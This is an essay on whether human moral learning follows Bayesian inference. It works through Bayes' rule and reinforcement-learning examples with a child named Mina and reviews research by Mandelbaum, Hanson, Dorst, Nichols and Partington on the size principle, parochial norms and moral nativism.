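# Is human moral learning Bayesian, and what follows for inferring values from behaviour?

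## What it would mean for moral learning to be Bayesian

Moral learning is the acquisition or change, through experience, of moral rules, judgements, concerns or motives. Some psychologists and philosophers hold that people learn morality by weighing hypotheses against evidence, following Bayes' rule for updating probabilities. Others hold that much of moral learning comes from reward and punishment, emotion, and attachment to particular people, each working through its own mechanism. *Moral Learning* (Cushman, Kumar and Railton, 2017) reviews the field and finds researchers borrowing formal tools from both Bayesian inference and reinforcement learning, along with some evidence that people use specialised mental systems in moral matters. The dispute also matters in practice, because anyone who infers a person's values from their choices has to assume something about how that person learns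 and decides.

Suppose Mina, who is four, watches her brother pull a toy truck out of their cousin's hands and sees their father scold him. Mina might learn that in this house nobody takes a toy from someone who is playing with it. She might learn what her father values, such as fairness, quiet, or the good opinion of the cousin's parents in the next room. Or she might come to care about something herself, such as whether her cousin cries. She can know the rule and be indifferent to it, and she can come to care about her cousin without forming any view of what her father wants. The rule and her father's values are facts that Mina can get right or wrong, so it is easy to say what would count as evidence about them. It is much less clear what she could be right or wrong about in coming to care.

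Suppose Mina does not know whether there is a rule against taking toys. She gives it a probability of 0.5, which is her prior. If the rule exists, her father scolds a taker 80 per cent of the time. If it does not, he still scolds 20 per cent of the time, because he is tired or the noise bothers him. Mina then sees him scold a taker. The probabilities of that scolding under the two hypotheses, 0.8 and 0.2, are the likelihoods. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood and rescales the results to add up to 1. The product is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for "rule" and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for "no rule". Dividing 0.4 by the total of 0.5 gives 0.8, which is her posterior, the probability she now gives to the rule. A second scolding would raise it to about 0.94. If her father had instead watched and stayed silent the first time, her probability would have fallen from 0.5 to 0.2. A Bayesian learner holds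 probabilities over hypotheses and revises them in this way.

Reinforcement learning needs no hypotheses. The learner assigns a value to an act and, after each outcome, corrects that value by a fraction of the prediction error, the difference between the outcome received and the outcome expected. Suppose Mina has enjoyed grabbing toys and values it at +1, a scolding is worth −1, and she corrects by a quarter of each error. The first time her father scolds her for grabbing, the outcome is 2 points worse than she expected, so the value drops to 0.5. The second scolding lowers it to about 0.13 and the third to about −0.16, after which she stops grabbing toys, though she has learned nothing about why she was scolded. This is the model-free version; a model-based learner also learns what consequences acts have and chooses by evaluating them. In the opening scene, Mina only watched her brother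 being scolded, so a reinforcement account of what she learned there has to add that the sight was unpleasant for her too.

The next day, Mina leaves the truck alone, and an observer, either a person or a program, tries to infer her values from this. If she wants to obey her father and has inferred a rule, her restraint reflects a belief and should vanish as soon as he tells her that the rule no longer applies. If three scoldings have given grabbing a negative value, her restraint should outlast the rule for a while. If she cares about her cousin, it should last whatever her father tells her. She acts the same way in all three cases, so the observer needs some view of how she learns to choose between them. The same is true of inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for the reward function (a numerical scale of what an agent values) that best explains the agent's behaviour.

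### Three strengths of the claim

In a modest sense, "moral learning is Bayesian" can mean that people's conclusions match those a Bayesian would reach from the same evidence. This claim is at what the vision scientist David Marr called the computational level of explanation. As Mandelbaum (2018) presents Marr's scheme in *Troubles with Bayesianism*, the computational level describes the problem a system has to solve, the algorithmic level describes the steps by which the system solves it, and the implementational level describes the physical machinery. People could match the Bayesian answer by any steps. For example, a child who copies whatever most adults around her do will, in most homes, end up with much the same rules as a child who weighs evidence. To refute the matching claim, a researcher has to measure people's priors and likelihoods separately, calculate the posterior, and find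 that their judgements reliably differ from it.

A stronger claim is that people's minds run an algorithm that approximates the calculation. Hardly anyone thinks people carry it out in full, because there are far too many hypotheses. Mandelbaum cites the psychologist Ansgar Endress's estimate that one Bayesian model of rule learning would require infants to process 900 imaginary syllable triplets a second. Defenders propose shortcuts, such as drawing a few samples from the posterior instead of computing all of it, and some argue that even one sample is often good enough for making decisions.

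Ordinary mistakes do not refute this version. An approximate Bayesian will make many when tired or distracted, and the experiments are mixed: in some, university students ignore background frequencies, while in others, four-year-olds use them correctly. Mandelbaum therefore sets a stricter test, finding a process that breaks Bayes' rule when it is working as it should. The copying child suggests a different test. Suppose she is among twenty adults and knows that they are all repeating what one neighbour told them. If she approximates Bayes' rule, she will treat what they say as little more than one piece of evidence, whereas if she is only copying, she will go along with the majority.

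The strongest claim is that one such process does all moral learning, so that children infer rules, other people's values and their own concerns in the same way. Mandelbaum calls the view that all mental processing is Bayesian "imperial" and the view that some of it is Bayesian "local", and he admits that the imperial view is an idealisation which perhaps no theorist holds exactly. A single good counterexample would refute the imperial view of moral learning, for instance a concern that someone acquires through being comforted or punished without any change in her beliefs. Gopnik, in *Probabilistic models as theories of children's minds*, makes the weaker claim that Bayesian inference is "one mechanism" by which children learn causal models from data. An account this limited could explain how children learn rules and still leave open how they come to care about them.

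### What a Bayesian learner would do

A Bayesian learner can generalise from one example. If Mina already thinks that household rules cover whole kinds of acts, one scolding over a truck will keep her from taking a doll. How far she should generalise depends partly on the size principle, under which randomly sampled examples that fit several nested rules give the most support to the narrowest. A reinforcement learner with a separate value for each act would need a separate scolding for the doll. But learning from one example is not decisive evidence that a learner is Bayesian. John Garcia and Robert Koelling found in 1966 that rats associate a taste with nausea after a single pairing, and few people would say that the rats hold a hypothesis. A reinforcement learner that spreads value across similar acts will also generalise from one example.

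A Bayesian should learn more slowly as she becomes more certain. Suppose Mina is estimating how often her father scolds toy-taking, and she starts by treating every frequency as equally likely, so her first estimate is one half. Bayes' rule then moves her estimate towards each new observation by a fraction of the prediction error: a third for the first observation, a quarter for the second, a twentieth for the eighteenth. Reinforcement learning uses a formula of the same form, but the simplest reinforcement learner keeps the fraction constant. This prediction also has an exception, because if Mina suspects that her father changes his rules from month to month, as a Bayesian she will treat old evidence as stale and keep the fraction high.

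The order of the evidence should make no difference, provided that the rule stays the same. Mina ends at 0.5 whether a scolding comes before a silence (0.5 to 0.8 to 0.5) or after it (0.5 to 0.2 to 0.5). People often fail this test. In an experiment by Eric Taylor and Woo-kyoung Ahn that Mandelbaum describes, participants read 20 patients' charts and concluded that one invented disease led to another. They then saw 20 more charts, in which a third disease led to both of the others. Participants kept their original hypothesis, and Taylor and Ahn could not reproduce the result with Bayesian models. In studies by Craig Anderson and colleagues, people formed a view on whether good firefighters are drawn to risk or avoid it, a question on which most had no opinion beforehand. They then held on to that view against contrary data, even when they had only imagined the connection at the start. None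 of these beliefs was a moral one, but they were beliefs about causes on which participants had nothing at stake, where Bayesian updating should work best.

Last, a Bayesian learner cannot predict the direction in which her belief will move. Before her father reacts, Mina thinks a scolding as likely as silence (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5), so her posterior is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.2, which average to her prior of 0.5. Mathematicians use the term martingale for a quantity whose expected future value equals its present value. The philosopher Kevin Dorst writes in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* that a Bayesian's current probability "always matches your best estimate of your future probability". If Mina expected to be surer of the rule tomorrow, she would already have reason to be surer today.

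### Hanson's argument from the direction of moral change

In *Choose: Cultural or Bayesian Morality*, the economist Robin Hanson (2023) uses these last two properties to argue that people do not acquire their morals as Bayesians. If moral change were rational updating, it should roughly follow a random walk over time, and it usually does not. Rational updating also does not explain the huge differences between cultures at any one time. Adults who learn how differently other cultures see things seldom become neutral and uncertain. They give more weight to the culture they met first, in childhood, whereas a Bayesian would draw the same conclusion whatever the order of the evidence. Hanson sees four possible responses. People can stop claiming that their morals hold for all times and places, admit that they did not choose them as Bayesians, become very uncertain about moral truth, or explain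 why their own circle is the exception.

The argument from direction is weaker than it looks, because the martingale property holds only from the learner's own point of view. Suppose the rule about toys really is in force. The father then scolds 80 per cent of the time, and the average posterior of many children like Mina is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, well above their starting 0.5. Each child is a perfect Bayesian, yet anyone who knew about the rule could have predicted which way the group's average belief would shift. A historian who finds centuries of moral opinion moving one way has therefore not shown that people were irrational, unless people at the start could have foreseen the direction.

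There is also less data than there seems to be. One shared argument or event can move millions of people at once, so the moral history of a civilisation may contain few independent steps, and a short random walk can look like a trend. A society's average opinion also isn't the belief of a single learner. Old people die and children start from their own priors, which Bayes' rule doesn't require to match their grandparents' posteriors. Hanson has also changed his premise a little. His later post *Beware Moral Fashion* describes moral fashion as more of a random walk after all, though a "not necessarily zero mean" one. That qualification matters because Bayesians would already have allowed for a drift they knew about.

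The argument is stronger against a person who can foresee the change. Dorst's example is Nathan, who has no political opinions and is about to move to a liberal university in a liberal city. Nathan can forecast that he will become more liberal. If he were a standard Bayesian, that forecast would have shifted his opinions before he moved. *Rational Polarization* argues that Nathan can still be rational, because when evidence is ambiguous, people can reasonably doubt their own reading of it, and updates that they should expect to make them more accurate can then be predictable. *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* defends the orthodox principle against this argument. Even if Dorst is right, he shows only that Nathan can be rational. Foreseeable change remains incompatible with ordinary Bayesian updating, which most models of moral learning use. But Mina, at four, has no forecast of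 how her culture will change her, so we can learn little about her case from Nathan's.

Childhood may influence people's values more than later experience because it provides more evidence, rather than because it comes first. Someone who has spent eighteen years in one culture and a few months reading about others has far more evidence from the first, and would favour it even if the order were reversed. A clean test would compare people who had the same total experience in opposite orders, such as children who moved from one country to another halfway through childhood and children who moved the other way at the same age.

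Readers of Hanson's post raised two further objections. The first was that some cultures may be nearer the truth than others, just as modern science is nearer the truth than Aztec science, so an informed person need not become neutral on hearing of disagreement. That is correct, but members of every culture can say the same with equal confidence, and Hanson asked for a reason to think one's own case special. The second objection was that morals may be goals, not beliefs. If so, Bayes' rule does not apply to them, and both Hanson's comparison and any claim that children acquire their moral concerns by Bayesian inference fail.

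### Priors that fit anything

Each test result could be reconciled with a Bayesian account by adding an assumption, such as that learners suspect rules change or have a prior about what rules are like. Critics object to this flexibility in Bayesian models generally. Jones and Love (2011), in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?*, call rational Bayesian models "significantly unconstrained" because modellers draw on little data about mental processes and seldom ground their assumptions about the environment in measurement. Bowers and Davis (2012), in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, add that a modeller can adjust the prior, the likelihoods and the utilities until the model fits, which makes the model unfalsifiable. Mandelbaum gives an example with utilities. Football goalkeepers facing a penalty usually jump before the kick, although waiting would save more goals.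 Michael Bar-Eli and colleagues argue that jumping is still optimal because keepers also want to minimise future regret, and would regret standing still more than jumping the wrong way. Priors can be adjusted in the same way to explain why the rats learn at once that a taste goes with nausea but never learn that a light or a sound does. A Bayesian can give them priors that no evidence will shift.

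A theorem from statistics makes the complaint more precise. Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, considered procedures for turning observations into decisions. Each procedure has a risk, the expected loss from wrong decisions, for every way the world might be. A Bayes solution minimises average risk under some prior. Wald proved that, under weak conditions, for any procedure that is not a Bayes solution, some Bayes solution does at least as well whatever the truth is. Roughly, then, if no other procedure would do better in every case, a procedure is the right one for someone with a suitable prior.

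Mina's case is small enough to work through. She sees her father react once to a grabbed toy and then decides whether to grab one herself. Let it cost her a point to grab when there is a rule, and a point to hold back when there is none. She has four policies:

| Policy | Error rate if there is a rule | Error rate if there is no rule | Priors for which it is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never grab | 0% | 100% | above 0.8 |
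| Always grab | 100% | 0% | below 0.2 |
| Grab only if he stayed silent | 20% | 20% | between 0.2 and 0.8 |
| Grab only if he scolded | 80% | 80% | none |

An experimenter who can choose the prior after seeing how the children behave can call three of these four children Bayesian, including the two who ignore the evidence. If the experimenter can also choose the likelihoods and utilities, the contrary child qualifies too, because she may think her father scolds as a joke, or she may enjoy defying him. *Is everyone Bayes?* (2011), a commentary on Jones and Love, sketches a proof that all behaviour is consistent with Bayesian rationality if priors, likelihoods and utilities are unconstrained.

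Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, shows that a person who decides by Wald's methods will always choose as if she were maximising expected utility, although her preferences may not fit expected utility at all. Even a cautious rule that guards against the worst case can produce such choices. An observer who sees only these choices therefore cannot tell whether she thinks in probabilities.

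However, the theorem concerns which procedures are worth using, and people may well use bad ones. *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021) concedes that the underlying standard is weak, since it requires only that no other procedure does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere. The theorem also supplies a prior for only one decision problem at a time. If Mina never grabs toys because her prior for the rule is above 0.8, the same prior should show in her answer when asked about the rule, in her surprise when a grab goes unpunished, and in her behaviour at her cousin's house if she expects the same rule there. A modeller who picks a new prior for each of these has no testable theory. The better studies of moral learning avoid this objection by measuring the prior in one task and using it unchanged to make predictions in the next, which can turn out wrong.

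The Bayesian modellers Chater, Goodman and colleagues replied to their critics in *The imaginary fundamentalists* that "Bayesian Fundamentalism" does not exist, and that researchers in the field care about algorithms, respect behavioural data and compare several models rigorously. Jones and Love had called such comparisons rare. Marcus and Davis later used case studies in *How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?* to argue that modellers are selective in both the tasks they report and the models they fit to them. Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) replied to Bowers and Davis in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)* that the two critics had misdescribed the purpose of Bayesian models and had not tested the framework against specific alternatives. Bowers and Davis answered that a Bayesian analysis cannot start without assuming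 that people are close to optimal, and that modellers then count a good fit as evidence of optimality.

Bayesians defend their method as a framework for stating particular hypotheses about what people assume. If that is right, critics can only refute those hypotheses one at a time, and it is fair to ask them for a rival that predicts better. But the defence also weakens the broader thesis that moral learning is Bayesian, because a good fit then supports only one set of assumptions in one task. Such a fit does not establish that people learn rationally in general, still less that they learn all of morality that way. *Don't throw out the Bayes with the bathwater* (2011) takes the moderate position that Bayesian models should meet the same empirical standards as any other model, which seems about right.

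### Beliefs that people protect

Mandelbaum looked for a result that no choice of prior could accommodate, and he believes he found one in a 1975 experiment by the psychologist Daniel Batson. Participants read an article, supposedly suppressed at the request of the World Council of Churches, reporting that newly discovered letters proved the New Testament a fraud. Believers who dismissed the article didn't change their belief in Jesus's divinity, while those who accepted it as true believed in his divinity more strongly than before. Someone who accepts a fact, takes it to count against a belief, and then holds that belief more strongly is not following Bayes' rule under any prior.

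Mandelbaum explains this with a "psychological immune system". Evidence against a belief causes discomfort, and people adjust their beliefs to escape it. The reaction is strongest for beliefs that are part of how they see themselves, and he places the belief that one is a good person near the centre of that self-image. If he is right, moral learning is especially unlikely to be Bayesian, at least when the lesson is that the learner has been behaving badly.

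Later work has weakened this evidence. *A New Foundation for Belief Updating?* (Haydar, 2025) points out that only twelve believers and eight non-believers in Batson's study accepted the article, all of them from one youth programme for high-school girls in New Jersey, and that nobody has meaningfully replicated the result. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter looked for the same kind of backfire on 52 issues, with more than 10,100 participants, and found none. Mandelbaum also cited *When Prophecy Fails*, though he regarded evidence from cults as merely suggestive. The book is the classic account of a flying-saucer group that supposedly redoubled its faith after the world failed to end in December 1954. According to *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025), the group's leader recanted, and the members dispersed and stopped trying to win converts.

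Another famous result has weakened. Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies, one in which states with the death penalty had lower murder rates and one in which they had higher rates. Each side reported becoming more convinced of its own view. In the replications that Haydar reviews, the effect appears when people describe afterwards how their opinion has changed, but disappears when experimenters measure the opinion before and after. Participants who reported becoming more convinced may have been declaring which side they were on.

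Bayes' rule requires some resistance to evidence. Henderson and Gebharter, in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, observe that prior opinion ought to play some part in how people take up evidence, so a charge of bias needs a standard for how much influence is too much. Suppose that Mina is 90 per cent sure of the rule about toys when a visiting aunt tells her that there isn't one. Mina thinks there is an even chance that the aunt knows the house rules; if she doesn't, her guess is as likely to be wrong as right. By Bayes' rule, Mina's confidence in the rule should fall from 0.9 to 0.75, and her trust in the aunt from 0.5 to about 0.17. A cousin who had the same initial trust in the aunt but was 90 per cent sure that there was no rule should now trust her more, at about 0.64. The two children now disagree about the aunt as well as the rule, though neither has reasoned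 badly.

Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp used more elaborate assumptions to build Bayesian models in which two people who see the same evidence change their beliefs in opposite directions. Mandelbaum finds these assumptions hard to believe, because the models reproduce the death-penalty result only if people think most others disagree with them, whereas people generally overestimate how many share their views. Jern and colleagues acknowledge that their models cannot explain why only people with strong prior opinions diverged in a study of beliefs about the Kennedy assassination.

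Haydar also presents findings that people revise their beliefs in the direction of the evidence. Children give up even basic assumptions about how objects move when they see enough evidence against them. Exposure to opposing views on Facebook during the 2016 American election was associated with less polarisation. When experimenters paid small sums for correct answers, partisans gave noticeably more moderate ones, which suggests that some stubborn answers are displays of loyalty. An observer who treated such answers as sincere would misjudge what those people believe.

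He does not dispute the firefighter studies. His explanation is that a mind with limited capacity cannot consult all its evidence, so it samples, favouring evidence that has proved useful before. It therefore samples the evidence that first produced a belief too often, and may not sample new evidence at all, even when the person has sincerely accepted it. The updating itself could still follow Bayes' rule.

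This preserves approximate Bayesianism, but at a risk that critics of flexible priors would recognise. Haydar grants that psychologists have a poor understanding of how the mind selects relevant evidence, and until they can predict what evidence a person will sample, the account can accommodate almost any failure to update. It also gives up the boldest Bayesian claim, because a process that favours whatever evidence has proved useful in the past is a form of reinforcement, and in Haydar's account it operates before any Bayesian inference begins.

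## Learning which moral rule is in force

The philosopher Shaun Nichols (2021), in *Rational Rules*, gives the fullest Bayesian account of how people learn moral rules. He argues that they use general-purpose statistical inference, the kind that also helps children learn what words mean. He uses this account to explain why people take most rules to forbid causing harm but not allowing it, and why they expect new rules to work the same way. He also uses it to explain why people assume that anything not forbidden is permitted, and why they think some moral claims hold everywhere and others only for a particular group. The theory explains how Mina learns the rule about toys, but it doesn't explain how she might come to care about her cousin.

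Nichols accepts that people also learn by reinforcement, but he doubts that they learn rules such as "respect your elders" that way. Parents can simply tell a child the rule, and he thinks only a sadistic parent would train her by punishment instead. Joshua May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, partly agrees, but adds that parents seldom spell out the exceptions, and that children may well learn by reinforcement that nobody gets punished for a white lie.

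Even a rule that parents state aloud can be ambiguous. From "Don't take people's toys", Mina cannot tell whether it is also wrong to stand by while her brother takes one. Her parents are unlikely to explain. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, cite an analysis of family conversations in which parents rarely taught young children moral rules explicitly, and mostly said "no" or "don't" when they did. Mina has to infer what the rule covers from a few examples of what her father condemns.

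### The size principle

Suppose Mina is considering two rules. The narrow one forbids ten kinds of act, all ways of taking things from another child. The broad one forbids those ten and ten more, which are ways of letting someone else take things. Suppose also that each violation her father condemns is a random draw from everything the rule forbids. Any particular kind of taking then has a 1 in 10 chance of being the example she hears about under the narrow rule, and a 1 in 20 chance under the broad one. One scolding for taking is therefore twice as probable under the narrow rule, and five independent scoldings, all for taking, are 2⁵ = 32 times as probable.

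In general, if a rule forbids *s* kinds of act, any particular series of *n* examples that all fall under it has a likelihood of (1/*s*)ⁿ. When two nested rules both fit the examples, the likelihood ratio in favour of the narrow rule is (size of the broad rule / size of the narrow rule)ⁿ. This is the size principle. Under the broad rule, the pattern in the examples would be a coincidence. If Mina's father objected just as much to standing by, he would probably have mentioned it at least once in five scoldings. Nichols illustrates the principle with dice. Someone rolls 1, 1, 3, 2, 1, 2, 4, 1 with either a four-sided or a ten-sided die. Both could produce the series, but it is about 1,500 times as probable with the four-sided one.

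If Mina starts out thinking the two rules equally likely, five scoldings raise her probability for the narrow rule to 32/33, or 0.97. If she instead starts out favouring the broad rule 10 to 1, perhaps because her parents are always telling her to look after smaller children, the odds after five scoldings are 32 to 10 for the narrow rule, a probability of 0.76. After three scoldings the odds would be 8 to 10, so she would still favour the broad rule. If she started at 100 to 1, she would favour the broad rule until the seventh scolding. But a single scolding for standing by would eliminate the narrow rule, whatever her prior, because that rule gives such an example a likelihood of zero.

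All of this depends on how the examples arise. *When in Rome, do as Bayesians do* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2020), an earlier report on the parochial-norms research, explicitly assumes that learners take violations to be random, independent samples from the true rule. Now suppose that Mina's father reacts to whatever she does, and that she grabs toys far more often than she stands by. Given that she grabbed five times, both rules lead her to expect five scoldings, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and she learns nothing about how far the rule extends. To learn something, she would need to notice occasions when she stood by and her father said nothing. Parents surely both react to what their children do and pick examples to teach with, so a tally of what they condemn is not enough to determine what a rational child should infer.

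### Three kinds of narrow rule

Nichols applies the principle to the distinction between doing and allowing. Mina's own broken promises are a small part of all broken promises. If adults only ever tell her off for breaking her own, she should conclude that she must keep her promises, not that she must minimise promise-breaking by everybody. A utilitarian would want the wider rule. *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) presents this as an alternative to two established explanations of such distinctions, one based on emotional reactions and the other on an innate moral grammar.

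The same reasoning applies to intended and merely foreseen harm. A boy might make a classmate cry to create a diversion, or he might set off the fire alarm knowing that she will cry. The harms people intend are a subset of the harms they knowingly cause, so a learner who hears only about intended harms should infer a rule against intended harm only.

A rule can also bind or protect only some people. Partington and colleagues give an example from the anthropologist Colin Turnbull, in which the Mbuti thought it wrong to steal from each other but fine to steal from villagers. This would be better described as a rule about victims. A child who hears people condemn only thefts within the group has better evidence for the narrow rule than for a general one.

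May points out that many everyday wrongs, such as unpaid debts, unwashed dishes and forgotten birthdays, are unintended omissions. Nichols can allow for these, since a learner who hears people complain about omissions should infer a rule that covers them. His theory then predicts that children will learn broad rules where adults often complain about omissions, as they do about housework, and narrow rules where adults complain only about acts.

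The 2016 experiments tested the distinction between doing and allowing. According to the blog post *Learning social rules* (2016), participants saw examples of someone breaking a rule through an action that caused an outcome, then judged new cases. They extended the rule to other actions that caused other outcomes, but not to cases in which a person failed to prevent an outcome. In *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, Ayars and Nichols (2017) report that one example of someone intentionally causing the outcome was enough for participants to infer that the rule was about acts.

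That result is hard to explain by the size principle alone. In Mina's case, one example favours the narrow rule by only 2 to 1, and most people would want stronger evidence before settling on an interpretation. The ratio could be higher if there are far more ways of allowing an outcome than of causing it. But the simpler explanation is that participants already expected the rule to be about acts, which leaves open where they got that expectation.

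### Learning what rules are usually like

Ayars and Nichols propose that people learn what kind of moral rule to expect from the rules they already know. They borrow the term "overhypothesis" from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who illustrated it with bags of marbles. Someone who opens several bags and finds that each contains marbles of a single colour can form the overhypothesis that bags are uniform in colour. If she then draws one blue marble from a new bag, she can conclude that the rest are blue. In the same way, a child who has learned twenty rules about acts will expect the twenty-first to be about acts.

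In their first study, participants learned either three rules that prohibited producing an outcome or three that prohibited allowing one. They then learned a new rule, and those who had learned the rules against allowing were more likely to think that the new rule also prohibited allowing. The second study compared people who had learned one such rule with people who had learned three, and found that learning three had a larger effect. The third study used a subtler manipulation, in which participants read examples either of laws that applied to deliberate acts or of laws that applied to accidents, as strict-liability laws do. Those who had read about accidents were more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents.

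Suppose a Bayesian learner starts by treating every possible proportion of rules about allowing as equally likely. After seeing one such rule, she should give a probability of 2/3 that the next is also about allowing, and after three, 4/5. But adults have already learned other rules. If a participant has learned twenty rules about acts, she should give a probability of only 2/23, or 0.09, after one rule about allowing, and 4/25, or 0.16, after three. In this model, a few examples can have a large effect only if participants treat the experiment's rules as a separate system, to which their experience of other rules hardly applies. That would be reasonable, though the examples might also work more simply, by reminding people that a rule can be about allowing.

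The studies show that adults' expectations about rules respond to evidence from other rules. Their expectation of act-based rules could therefore have come from experience, as Ayars and Nichols say, but it could also be innate and open to being overridden by experience. To tell which is true, researchers would need to study children who had not yet learned many rules, or children who grew up with unusually many rules about outcomes.

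### Hibbles, Glerks and ribbons

The most exact test of the size principle in rule learning is a 2023 study by Partington and colleagues of parochial norms, which are rules that apply to some groups and not others. A popular view is that people are tribal learners, who automatically assume that a group's members ought to do what the group does. For example, children who hear that Hibbles eat one kind of berry and Glerks another tend to say that it is not okay for a Glerk to eat the Hibbles' berry. Partington and colleagues tested whether people could learn parochial norms through statistical inference, without this bias.

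The researchers showed 480 adults, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an island with about 100 inhabitants. In all but one condition, two groups lived there, the Hibbles and the Glerks, and about 35 per cent of each group wore a ribbon. Participants watched a video that picked out four ribbon-wearers, all from the same group, with the words "This is against the rule." They then judged whether a ribbon-wearer from the other group was also breaking the rule. The group in the video made up 20, 50, 80 or 100 per cent of the population, depending on the condition. Four random violators would rarely all come from a group that made up only 20 per cent of the population, so in that condition the size principle strongly favours a rule for that group alone. At 80 per cent, the same pattern is only weak evidence for such a rule. Both groups wore ribbons equally often, so a bias based on what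 groups usually do would predict no difference between conditions.

A second study tested 120 children aged 5 to 8 in the 20 and 80 per cent conditions. The table gives the share of participants who applied the rule to the other group, alongside the prediction of a simple Bayesian model with equal priors. The last column, calculated from these figures, gives the prior odds in favour of a rule for everyone that the model would need to match the adults, assuming the share of "against the rule" answers equals the posterior probability.

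| Size of the group in the video | Model | Adults | Children | Prior odds needed to match adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 1% | 28% | 52% | about 240 to 1 |
| 50% | 6% | 39% | not tested | about 10 to 1 |
| 80% | 29% | 48% | 55% | about 2 to 1 |
| 100% | 50% | 70% | not tested | about 2 to 1 |

The adults' answers move in the direction the size principle predicts, but the children's depend on age. In the 20 per cent condition, 66 per cent of answers from the 5- and 6-year-olds extended the rule to the other group, against 38 per cent from the 7- and 8-year-olds. The researchers also classified each trial by its whole pattern of answers, leaving out the 22 per cent in which a child did not apply the rule even to the group in the video. The older children restricted the rule to that group in 33 per cent of trials when it was small and 18 per cent when it was large. The younger children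 did so in 8 and 15 per cent of trials respectively, so their judgements showed no sign of the size principle. These children did somewhat better when they stated the rule in their own words.

Both adults and children generalised more widely than the model predicted. Partington and colleagues conclude that people have a prior in favour of inclusive rules, the opposite of tribalism. Learners need some such prior to generalise. A learner who gave equal probability to every logically possible rule would always end up favouring the one that covers only the cases she has seen, such as a rule against these four Glerks wearing these four ribbons.

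But the last column of the table counts against this explanation, because no single prior fits the adults' answers. Fitting them takes prior odds of about 240 to 1 in one condition and 2 to 1 in another, since the answers change with group size much less than Bayes' rule requires. Perhaps people have very different priors and each person gives whichever answer she finds more probable. But then more than a quarter of adults must have started with odds of at least 625 to 1 that a rule about ribbons applied to everyone. This explanation also brings back the flexible-prior problem, because a suitable spread of priors could fit any result in which the share rises with group size. Another possibility is that many participants did not treat the four violators as a random sample. Researchers could test these explanations by asking people what they expect of the rule before showing them any violations,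 and by telling some of them how the examples were chosen.

The experiment also concerned ribbons and hats, and people may have different priors about harm. Partington and colleagues cite evidence that children apply moral rules to everyone but conventional rules only to a group. These doubts don't undermine their main conclusion that people can infer a narrow rule from the evidence, without a tribal bias. The experiment doesn't show how often people do so outside the laboratory.

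### What nobody has forbidden

No set of rules mentions everything. If Mina's parents have never said anything about climbing on the shed, she needs a principle for deciding whether she may. The Natural Liberty Principle permits whatever nobody has forbidden, and the Residual Prohibition Principle forbids whatever nobody has permitted. Nichols thinks people infer which one applies by considering what a helpful teacher would say. A teacher who knows the rules and wants to be informative will list the exceptions, since that list is shorter. If the teacher lists prohibitions, most other things are probably allowed.

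*Underdetermination and Obligation Rules* (Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues, 2023) reports a replication of an experiment by Shaun Nichols and Jerry Gaus on how people judge actions that no rule mentions. Eighty adults read about a farm with four coloured barns and a rule book for mice that contained only two rules. Half of the adults read that mice must not visit the red or the yellow barn, and the other half read that mice were allowed to visit those two. They then rated whether a mouse was allowed to visit the green barn, from 1 (no) to 6 (yes). The average rating was 5.74 after the prohibitions and 1.93 after the permissions. The researchers told a similar story to 103 children aged 4 to 6. After two prohibitions, 25 of 35 children said that the green barn was okay. After two permissions, 23 of 34 said that it was not, a result just short of statistical significance.

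Adults and children differed when the rules were obligations. Told that mice *must* visit the red and yellow barns, adults leaned slightly towards thinking the green one was permitted, though not reliably, while 23 of 33 children said it was not okay. Older children were also more likely than younger ones to infer liberty from prohibitions. This pattern fits the idea that people infer a principle from the kind of rules they hear better than the idea that everyone is born with a principle of liberty. But telling adults that the book contained only two rules made the task easy enough for anyone who understands ordinary conversation to solve, so it provides little evidence about how children cope when they do not know how many rules there are.

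Nichols gives a similar explanation of why people think that stealing is wrong everywhere but regard a ban on marrying one's cousin as a local matter. In his analogy, retold by May, an Australian child learns that July is a winter month and may at first suppose that this is true everywhere. Then she sees films in which people treat July as summer. The best explanation is that July is winter in her hemisphere and summer in theirs. In *Rational learners and metaethics*, Ayars and Nichols report experiments in which people used the degree of consensus about a claim to infer whether it was universally true. This is reasonable, because disagreement is more probable if a claim is true only relative to a group. The inference is weaker when people agree because they have copied each other, or disagree because one side has made a mistake.

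### The argument for an innate moral grammar

Nichols developed his theory as an answer to moral nativists, including John Mikhail, Susan Dwyer and Gilbert Harman, who think that much of the structure of morality is innate. They take their model from Noam Chomsky's theory of language, and they assume that moral judgements draw on an integrated body of information in the mind, perhaps something like a grammar. Stich (2006) finds the same assumption in Socrates' search for definitions and in John Rawls's project of describing people's moral capacity.

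The nativists' main argument is the poverty of the stimulus. Children as young as three have a subtle understanding of rules. The evidence they receive is thin, consists largely of "no" and "don't", and fits many rules that no child ever adopts. Adults rarely tell them where a rule stops applying. If children reliably learn the right rule anyway, the evidence alone cannot explain how, and nativists conclude that children also rely on an innate moral grammar.

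Nichols replies that there is more evidence than there seems to be, because a learner who uses the size principle can learn from what adults leave out. If adults never condemn anyone for allowing a harm, that omission counts against a rule that also forbids allowing harm. Children learn what "dog" means in much the same way, without anyone listing all the things that are not dogs.

Mikhail objects that this solves too easy a problem. He argues that children acquire something like a legal code, with prohibitions of assault and fraud, defences such as duress, provocation and mistake of fact, a duty to rescue, and a ban on taking unreasonable risks. Many of these require people to compare what someone did with what she could have done instead. Showing that adults can tell an act-based rule from an outcome-based one falls well short of showing how a child could learn all this.

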